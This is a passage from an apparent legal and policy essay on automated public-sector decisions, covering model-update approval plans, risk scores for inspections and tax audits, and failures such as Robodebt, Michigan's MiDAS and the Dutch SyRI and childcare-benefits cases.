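Officials must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The court therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision unless officials control and validate the revisions. *Amendement n° CL237*, by National Assembly member Forteza (2018), had added the duty to explain.

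The ruling allows machine learning, and even frequent retraining, as long as officials approve each new version. It does not require them to tell the public what an approved version will do, such as cause the 3,000 extra refusals in the disability example. They could not fully automate disability claims in any case, because those claims depend on health data.

The duty to explain each decision in detail may well exclude more language models than the passage on self-revision does, since even a model that never changes can be hard to explain. But the ruling, like Germany's section 35a, covers only fully automated decisions, so officials may be able to avoid it by formally approving every output.

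### Approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 statute, a manufacturer can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application and later make the changes the plan describes without applying again, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains.

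A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025). The first lists the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. The second sets out how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, with the pass mark fixed in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and FDA suggests setting clear limits on any updates the software makes automatically. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face seizure of the device or a court order. FDA also recommends a public summary of the plan and labelling that tells users about the changes.

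The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers used no patient's data in more than one stage of training and testing, and they checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in particular subgroups.

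The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not say how detailed that definition must be. *Update Opacity* (2026) suggests that organisations could voluntarily adopt the act's approach for other AI systems.

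A benefits agency could include a plan for changing the model in its original proposal. The plan might allow yearly retraining on newly decided claims, provided that the refusal rate changes by no more than two percentage points, overall and for each group, and that accuracy does not fall. Any update outside those limits would need new notice and comment. Because the public would already have commented on the limits, an update within them would apply the rule, much as an agency applies a formula when it uses a new price index. This seems the best answer to the problem in *Perez*, because the agency would not have to argue about whether each update is an amendment. A plan that permitted any update would bring the problem back, and no plan could go beyond the principle Congress set in the statute.

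The comparison with medical devices has limits. FDA reviews somebody else's plan, whereas a benefits agency would be approving its own and so would need an outside reviewer. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, but officials may disagree indefinitely about whether a claimant can work. There is also little experience with language models, since FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by June 2026.

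Few manufacturers use these plans even where they fit. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Researchers could find all four elements they looked for, including a plan for notifying users, in only 72% of the 43. They did not identify why so few manufacturers use the plans. One possible reason is that it is hard to predict which improvements a model will need.

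### Freezing the system or changing it silently

The main objection to new procedure is that it would stop agencies from improving their systems, and Caputo accepts that requiring full process for every minor adjustment would do this. Experience with medical devices supports the objection. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) report in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year, and that manufacturers have had to apply repeatedly as they update their software. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly predicts that AI will advance faster than agencies can write rules about it.

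Delaying a model update for notice and comment can hurt the people the procedure is supposed to protect. If a model refuses 500 eligible people a month and an update would fix the error, a year's delay means 6,000 more wrong refusals. An agency that rents its model may also be unable to keep the old version, because suppliers retire old models.

But without any procedure, nobody outside the agency would know that the standard had changed, so nobody could comment on the change, petition against it or sue over it. In the disability example, each claimant sees one refusal letter, and the rule it cites reads the same as before. Only someone with the statistics could tell that the agency was refusing 3,000 more people. *AEGIS* describes a similar gap in medicine, where the FDA's database of harmful events misses a gradual decline in performance because no single reportable event occurs.

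The freezing objection is convincing against requiring full procedure for every update, but much less convincing against a trigger. Most routine updates would presumably stay within two points, and the agency would only have to test and log them. The public has most reason to hear about the larger updates, and the lighter notice need not take long because the agency will already have the figures from its own tests.

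Some urgent fixes will exceed the limit. If an update would end 500 wrong refusals a month, the agency could invoke the APA's good-cause exception, install the update immediately and take comments afterwards. Courts read that exception narrowly, so the agency should be ready to show that the old version was doing serious harm. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version and the agency cannot switch back, the comments will come too late to matter much, so the agency has one more reason to bargain for access to old versions.

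## Choosing whom to inspect or audit

An agency can rarely check everyone a rule covers. Officials have long chosen whom to check by complaint, hunch, rota or lottery. Many agencies now use a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely a person or firm is to be breaking the rules. Most of these scores come from statistical models much simpler than an LLM, and some come from just a list of points. Being selected can be hard on people, even though it is not a penalty. Welfare investigators in Amsterdam can demand an applicant's bank statements and visit the applicant's home, according to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom.

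### How a risk score works

Suppose the transport agency has to enforce its brake rule against 10,000 hauliers and has enough staff for 500 inspections a year. It could build a score in four steps:

1. Staff collect past cases, say 2,000 old inspections. For each one they record what the agency knew beforehand, such as the age of the trucks and any earlier violations, and what the inspector found.
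2. They choose an outcome to predict, called the target variable. It might be a brake fault serious enough to take a truck off the road.
3. Software finds patterns in the old cases and uses them to score all 10,000 hauliers. A score of 0.30 means an estimated 30% chance of a serious fault.
4. The agency ranks the hauliers and inspects the top 500. The cut-off is whatever score the 500th haulier has.

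If budget cuts leave staff for only 300 inspections, the hauliers ranked 301 to 500 go uninspected, although their brakes are no better than before. Staffing also affects which violations an agency pursues. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that between 2010 and 2019 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost 15% of the examiners who audit by mail, but 25% to 40% of those who audit in person, who mostly examine people with higher incomes.

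What a model is trained to predict matters at least as much as the cut-off. The IRS has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported, not by how much. Ranking taxpayers this way puts someone with a 90% chance of owing $200 above someone with a 50% chance of owing $20,000, although the expected amounts are $180 and $10,000.

### How old inspections shape new ones

An agency learns who is breaking the rules only among the people it checks, so its records reflect its past choices about whom to check. Suppose the north and the south each have 5,000 hauliers, and 10% in each region have faulty brakes. Inspectors have visited 1,600 hauliers in the north and 400 in the south, and found 160 and 40 with faults. If a model trained on these records treats uninspected hauliers as compliant, the north looks four times as risky as the south (3.2% against 0.8%). The agency then sends more inspectors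 north, they find more faults there, and the gap looks even wider in the next model.

Training only on inspected hauliers avoids that mistake, because the rate is then 10% in both regions. But this works only if inspectors chose hauliers in the same way everywhere. If southern inspectors visited only firms that someone had complained about, their results would exaggerate the risk in the south.

*Tax Enforcement* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a less obvious loop at the IRS. GAO found that the division auditing tax credits aims for a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra money. If a taxpayer never answers the letters, the IRS disallows the claim and counts the audit as a change. Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups, and half of those who reply have made an error. If 40 people in the first group don't reply, its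 no-change rate is 30%. If only 10 in the second group don't reply, its rate is 45%. The first group looks like the better target only because fewer of its members reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond, and the division uses past results to plan new audits.

### Tax audits of Black taxpayers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though the agency does not record race. They studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for tax year 2014. They estimated race from each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood, and checked the method against records in which people had stated their race.

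Much of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. The IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. To find out why, the researchers turned to nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers. These show what the IRS would have found among people it would not normally pick, so the researchers could simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants:

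| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Targeting overclaimed credits, which often involve a child who does not qualify, nearly reproduces the actual racial disparity in audits. Government documents confirm that the main selection program was designed to find these claims. However, the claimants who owe the largest unpaid sums are those who hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Targeting the largest sums instead would therefore reverse the disparity and find more unpaid tax per audit, but each audit would be more expensive because business income is harder to check.

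The IRS had a good reason to focus on these credits, which the White House budget office lists among the programmes most prone to improper payments. But focusing on them was a policy choice with large consequences, and an official should have had to defend it openly. The target also may not explain the whole gap. Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that data on matters such as child custody predict less well for Black claimants, which may add to it.

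In September 2023, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) told Congress that internal work had confirmed the study's general findings. The agency promised fewer audits of these credits, changed how its score uses information about where children live, and planned two pilots of new selection methods. It also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from some categories and began picking the most productive ones, according to an advisory subcommittee's letter published by the Treasury Department (2024).

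*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reviews the agency's progress. The responsible division started 86,521 audits of the credit in fiscal 2024, down 53% from 183,607 a year earlier. This reduces the racial gap across all taxpayers, but not necessarily among claimants. If the audit rate fell from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants, the IRS would still audit Black claimants nearly three times as often. As of May 2025, the IRS had no results from the pilots and no measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

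Staff losses have since made good selection more important. The IRS lost thousands of employees, including auditors, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report that found the agency now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not assessed the risks of some of them.

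### Why selection is hard to challenge

American courts seldom review an agency's enforcement choices. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections that it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce, because the agency has to weigh its resources and priorities. Congress can overcome the presumption by setting enforcement priorities in a statute.

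*Chaney* protects an agency's decision to leave someone alone. A haulier who objects to being inspected faces different obstacles. Courts normally review only final decisions, and opening an inspection isn't one. If the haulier is later fined and contests it, the judge will mostly consider whether the brakes were faulty, not why the inspector came. A constitutional claim of discrimination generally requires proof that officials intended to discriminate. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges racially selective prosecution must show that officials spared similar people of other races to get access to the government's files. A score that does not use race would probably survive such a claim, even if its effects were as unequal as those Elzayn and colleagues found.

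There are two useful exceptions. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a business can generally refuse a surprise workplace-safety inspection until the agency gets a warrant. The agency can get one by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, so it might have to explain a risk score to a judge. This may not help a haulier, because courts make exceptions for closely regulated industries. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit struck down a plan to inspect dangerous workplaces unless they joined a programme with stricter standards than the law required. The plan effectively imposed new duties, so it needed notice and comment. An ordinary ranking of hauliers by risk would be harder to challenge on that ground.

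Secrecy is often the bigger problem. Stanford HAI (2023) explains that before the study of tax audits, the question was hard to investigate because returns and selection methods were confidential. Researchers got access through a 2021 executive order on racial equity, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The IRS keeps its audit criteria confidential so that taxpayers cannot manipulate their risk of an audit. That is a good reason to hide a threshold for business deductions, since people could claim just below it, but a weak reason to hide the use of past violations, because taxpayers can influence that criterion only by not committing violations.

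### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

Dutch judges have been more willing to examine a scoring system as a whole. SyRI ("system risk indication") linked records held by different public bodies to find possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education and health insurance. The system replaced names with codes and awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones. It flagged anyone whose total was above a cut-off. Analysts then reviewed the flagged cases with the names restored and sent risk reports to the bodies that had asked for the search. Nobody told people that they were the subject of a report, and they could find out only by asking.

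In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government should use new technology against it. But it struck down the legislation because it violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the indicators or the model, even to the court, so nobody could verify that the intrusion was justified.

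The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that this would turn up more irregularities there and so confirm the districts' bad reputation, much as with the northern hauliers. The judges found a real risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background, and no way to check whether the safeguards prevented this, though they did not find that it had discriminated. Human review was not enough, because the analysts' method was also secret.

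In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming help with childcare costs. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the risk model used whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and judged this discriminatory. The government resigned in 2021. The harm came from officials' accusations and demands for repayment, but the model helped to determine which families faced them.

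Other European systems have drawn similar complaints. Rotterdam suspended a welfare-fraud model after Lighthouse Reports showed that it scored people on factors such as mental health history and the languages they spoke. Denmark uses the "Really Single" algorithm to find benefit claimants with an undeclared partner, partly by checking for "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, according to GIJN, an investigative journalism network. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes.

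### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model for selecting which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. It also gave journalists the code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing the real data, so it ran the journalists' tests on that data for them.

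The first version flagged too many migrants. The error rates that Lighthouse Reports published work out as follows:

| For every 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who didn't need investigating | 26% | 44% |

The third row makes the model look harsher on Dutch applicants, and the fourth makes it look much harsher on everyone else. Both are correct. In this data, about 60% of non-Dutch applications needed investigating, against 47% of Dutch ones. When the underlying rates differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise every measure at once, so someone has to choose which to equalise. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

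The city then gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and non-Western applicants whose files had not. It gave less weight to the other cases. In tests, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The improvement did not last. The City of Amsterdam reports that in 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, with an enforcement employee checking the labels. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the right ones. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

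Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model probably overestimated wrongdoing. A higher cut-off would have corrected for that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

Participants disagree about the lesson. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the experiment as disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting one bias could leave others, such as bias against migrant women. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, also thinks it is almost impossible to prevent all discrimination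 by technical means.

But the city's own tests had shown that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and ending the pilot returned the decisions to those caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. That is a fair question about bias, but it doesn't justify keeping Smart Check, which was also meant to reduce investigations and instead increased them.

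### Whether scoring beats a hunch

The argument for scoring is that a good score lets an agency investigate fewer honest people. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home. Even now, more than half of its investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

A risk score can be much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 3% of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applications will flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. About 80% of its flags are wrong, compared with 97% for random checks, so an investigator should still expect any given flagged applicant to be innocent.

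The best evidence of benefits comes from American workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which the federal safety agency assigned some inspections at random, and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to choose the workplaces. They measured the effect of inspections but simulated the gain from better targeting on past data, as in the tax study. Smart Check also did well on past data, so an agency should confirm any such gain in live use before relying on it.

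### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should start with the target variable and the reason for choosing it. If the brake score predicted any violation rather than a fault likely to cause a crash, inspectors would go after paperwork errors instead of dangerous trucks. The reviewer should also ask what the agency counts as a success, which may include people who never replied. Rerunning the selection with one or two other targets would show who gains and who loses, as it did for the tax credit.

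The reviewer should next check error rates by group, using four counts for each group (rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left alone and wrongly left alone). Anyone can calculate all the fairness measures from these counts, whereas an agency that reports a single figure can pick the measure that makes its model look best. With the same counts for the inspectors' own choices, the reviewer could also tell whether the score is worse than the choices it replaces.

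An agency cannot fill in the last two counts unless it also checks some people the score would not select, so it needs a randomly selected comparison group. Suppose the transport agency reserves 50 of its 500 inspections for hauliers picked at random. If 135 of the other 450 inspections find serious faults (30%) and 5 of the random ones do (10%), inspections chosen by the score find faults three times as often as random ones. Reserving the 50 inspections would mean missing at most about ten faults a year. Fifty inspections are too few to compare groups of hauliers, since even the true fault rate among all hauliers could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The agency would have to pool several years' results to make those comparisons. The random inspections would also keep the next model from being trained only on firms that the last one flagged.

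Finally, the reviewer should see what the agency tells the people it selects. If the agency tells a haulier that two of its trucks failed brake tests in March, the haulier can point out that it sold those trucks in February. It has nothing to answer if the agency says only, "Our system identified your firm as high-risk." If advance notice would let a firm hide the evidence, the agency can give the reason when the inspector arrives or soon afterwards. The agency should tell a haulier in the comparison group that it was chosen at random.

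## Automated debts, penalties and benefit cuts

When a bad risk score sends an inspector to a haulier, the inspector can still find that the brakes are fine. Some agencies have automated the decision itself, using software to determine whether a person owes money, committed fraud or needs less care. The best-known failures predate LLMs and involved spreadsheets, decision trees and simple arithmetic. For most of these systems, courts and official inquiries later established what the software calculated, which legal step it skipped and who had objected.

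### Robodebt

Australia's working-age benefits depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

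Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose, with simplified rules, that someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and draws benefit for the next 13 fortnights with no other income. The person reports all this correctly and owes nothing. Averaging divides the A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight. If the rules disregard the first A$150 and cut the benefit by half of the rest, the software calculates that each payment was (500 − 150) ÷ 2 = A$175 too high, which produces a false debt of A$2,275 over 13 fortnights. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert who reported to the later royal commission explained in The Conversation.

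Before claiming a debt, the department needed evidence of what the person had earned each fortnight. Instead, it asked the person to explain the difference, and if they gave no adequate explanation, it treated the average as their real income. It then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. To prove the department wrong, someone might need payslips from a casual job that had ended five years earlier.

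In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the latest settlement, quotes the royal commission's account of events before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the statute. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the whole package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

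Recipients noticed quickly once the letters went out. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The tribunal that heard welfare appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next recipient had to start again. The department stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning.

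The Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025).

The inquiry also made thousands of documents public, which allowed victims to reopen a class action they had settled in 2021 for about A$112 million and allege misfeasance in public office. To prove this, they would have had to show that officials knew the scheme was unlawful and likely to harm people, or were recklessly indifferent to both. The court did not rule on the allegation because the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, comprising up to A$475 million in compensation, A$60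 million for administration and A$13.5 million in legal costs. Justice Beach approved the settlement on June 23, 2026.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS. After A$35 million goes to the firm that funded the litigation, the average share is roughly A$3,500. Most people who choose a quick fixed payment will get A$1,750 or A$1,000, while those who can prove serious harm may get much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed ones from mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

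Press reports put the total cost of the settlements at more than A$2 billion, but that figure seems to include debts the government cancelled without collecting. If the government has refunded everything it collected, the cash cost is about 751 + 112 + 548.5 = A$1,411.5 million, not counting the inquiry or staff time.

### Michigan's fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began handling unemployment claims in October 2013, made a similar mistake and then, much worse, treated the resulting discrepancies as hidden income. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread the income that employers reported for each quarter over every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then spent eight weeks out of work would appear to have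 earned $500 a week for all 13 weeks and to have hidden that income in the last eight.

After such a discrepancy, MiDAS automatically sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, due in ten days, and ran the answers through a decision tree. If claimants chose certain answers or did not reply, the software automatically issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money by seizing tax refunds and wages. According to the claimants' complaint, quoted in a 2019 appeal ruling on vLex, the questionnaires did not explain why the agency suspected fraud, and many were sent to online accounts that people had stopped using.

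*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Justia) explains that Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS did not establish intent, because an unanswered message in a dormant account is not evidence that anyone lied.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The reviewed cases included at least 20,000 false accusations, but the 93% rate may not hold for the rest. Bad data contributed to the errors. Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained pointed to a major fault in importing information into the $47 million system, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

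Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project for unemployed workers, objected to Michigan Public (2015) that the software had replaced human adjudicators. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who directed policy at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees, advice that "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* also records that the agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. Even then, when the US Labor Department advised that an automated system may not make fraud findings, the director replied that the regulations contained no such limit.

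The lawsuits took much longer than the 22 months the system ran unchecked. In *Bauserman*, a state class action filed in 2015, Michigan's highest court ruled in 2019 that only people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015, could take part (State of Michigan, 2022). In 2022, the court decided that they could seek damages. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The payments average about $6,700 each before legal fees. Most of the people falsely accused were not in the class.

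A federal lawsuit against Geskey and the director failed in 2023. The appeals court had said in 2019 that any reasonable official would know not to take people's property without proper notice and a hearing. But the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took anything from them. No earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate, so the two officials were immune, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* The law on official immunity tends to favour the first officials to automate, because there is rarely a precedent about a new kind of system.

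### When the law changed and the software didn't

Robodebt's method never complied with the statute, but one of the central steps in the software behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework became unlawful only when Parliament changed a single word.

The framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, job searches and other compulsory tasks. Someone who fails persistently loses the benefit and must wait four weeks before applying again. Until April 2022 the law said that the authorities "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The software did not allow for this decision, because it cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded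 a failure without a reasonable excuse.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how nobody caught this. The employment department, which drafted the change, believed the new wording only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how automated the process was, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia, which pays the benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". It raised no further concerns after the department replied that nothing would change.

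Quality checks missed the error because they mostly tested whether decisions followed the procedure, and everyone assumed that the procedure was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations, including about four months after it received draft legal advice.

The system unlawfully cancelled 985 payments to 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using the employment service. By December 1, 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman found this process unfair too, because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove how much the government's error had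 cost them.

Germany's section 35a would have exposed the problem immediately, because it forbids full automation once the law gives officials a choice. Australian law treats a program's output as the official's own decision, but that rule could not replace the judgment Parliament now required. The Ombudsman notes that courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies not to automate any discretion without independent legal advice.

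Deloitte also reviewed the software and concluded that nobody could vouch for the system's decisions, but its report cited works that did not exist. The Ombudsman's findings come from a separate investigation.

The government has begun to restart the framework. On October 26, 2026, DEWR, the employment department, resumed two kinds of penalty, including payment cancellations for people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. Welfare groups had opposed the restart because of unresolved legal concerns, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). In discussing the four-week provision, the Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian story that more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally. Cancellations for persistent failures remain paused until people are making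 the decisions, probably in early 2027, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* by Duggan, the department's head.

### Secret formulas in Idaho, Arkansas and Houston

The arithmetic in the Australian and Michigan cases was easy to criticise once people knew about it. Three other American lawsuits concerned formulas that the people affected could not examine or understand.

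Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care outside institutions. Around 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply, and the state refused to disclose the formula, which it considered a trade secret, until a lawsuit forced it to. The formula was a spreadsheet that predicted each person's costs from an assessment. The state had built it from records so poor that it had discarded most of them. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the tool was so unreliable that using it to set budgets violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The state settled the following year and agreed to develop a new method.

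In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could not explain the cut. During the litigation, lawyers and experts found that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. A state judge struck the method down in 2018 because the human services department had not followed Arkansas's notice-and-comment law by properly announcing that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. Public comments from nurses might well have exposed the errors before anyone lost care.

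Houston's school district rated teachers partly by comparing their pupils' test results with predictions from a private company's software. The district aimed to dismiss most of the teachers with low scores. The company kept its software secret, so teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct one mistake because that meant recalculating everyone else's score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. The judge accepted that the company could keep its software secret, but reasoned that the district could then be stopped from using the scores to fire people. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they cannot verify.

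The Houston judge's approach is a good answer to suppliers who invoke trade secrets. An agency does not have to disclose the supplier's code if it stops relying on the results.

### The faults these systems share

The same four faults recur, though no single system had all of them to the same degree:

| Fault | Clearest example |
|---|---|
| The person has to disprove the agency's claim | Robodebt turned a missing payslip into a debt |
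| The notice does not explain the decision | MiDAS asked about fraud without saying what it suspected |
| The code departs from the statute | The compliance software ignored the change from "must" to "may" |
| Officials disregard warnings from inside | Michigan kept the decision trees that its own policy director opposed |

Shifting the burden of proof probably did the most damage. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 letters to people who owe nothing, and 30% never reply because they have moved, are ill or do not understand the letter. If silence counts as proof, the agency creates 3,000 false debts. More accurate matching would reduce the number of these letters but not the share that become debts. The agency may even record the 3,000 debts as successful recoveries, much as the IRS counts an audit as productive when the taxpayer does not reply.

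Unexplained notices make this worse, because people can correct an error only if they can see it. If a Robodebt letter had stated that the debt was calculated from an assumed income of A$500 each fortnight, the person in the example could have spotted the mistake at once. People in Michigan needed to know the employer, the weeks and the amount in dispute, but the state's notices gave only some of this information, and only after the software had already found fraud.

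Internal warnings failed because the people who had doubts could not stop the system. An agency could adopt a rule to suspend harmful automated decisions as soon as a lawyer advises in writing that they may be unlawful. If the department had paused the compliance software in September 2023, the software would have cancelled about 360 fewer payments, based on its average of about 36 cancellations a month. The rule would sometimes delay lawful penalties, but an agency can impose those later, while a family evicted for missing rent cannot undo the eviction.

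The royal commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm that Robodebt did. Automation increased the scale of that harm, since staff working by hand could never have raised so many debts, but income averaging would have been just as unlawful if staff had done it themselves. Putting a person back into the process helps only if that person can ask what someone really earned and refuse to raise the debt.

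Gilman (2026) discusses MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal as examples of "robo-adjudication", and wants welfare agencies to put support first. This would change the agencies' purpose as well as their procedures. They would still need to recover real overpayments, and would need a fair way to establish them.

### What due process requires

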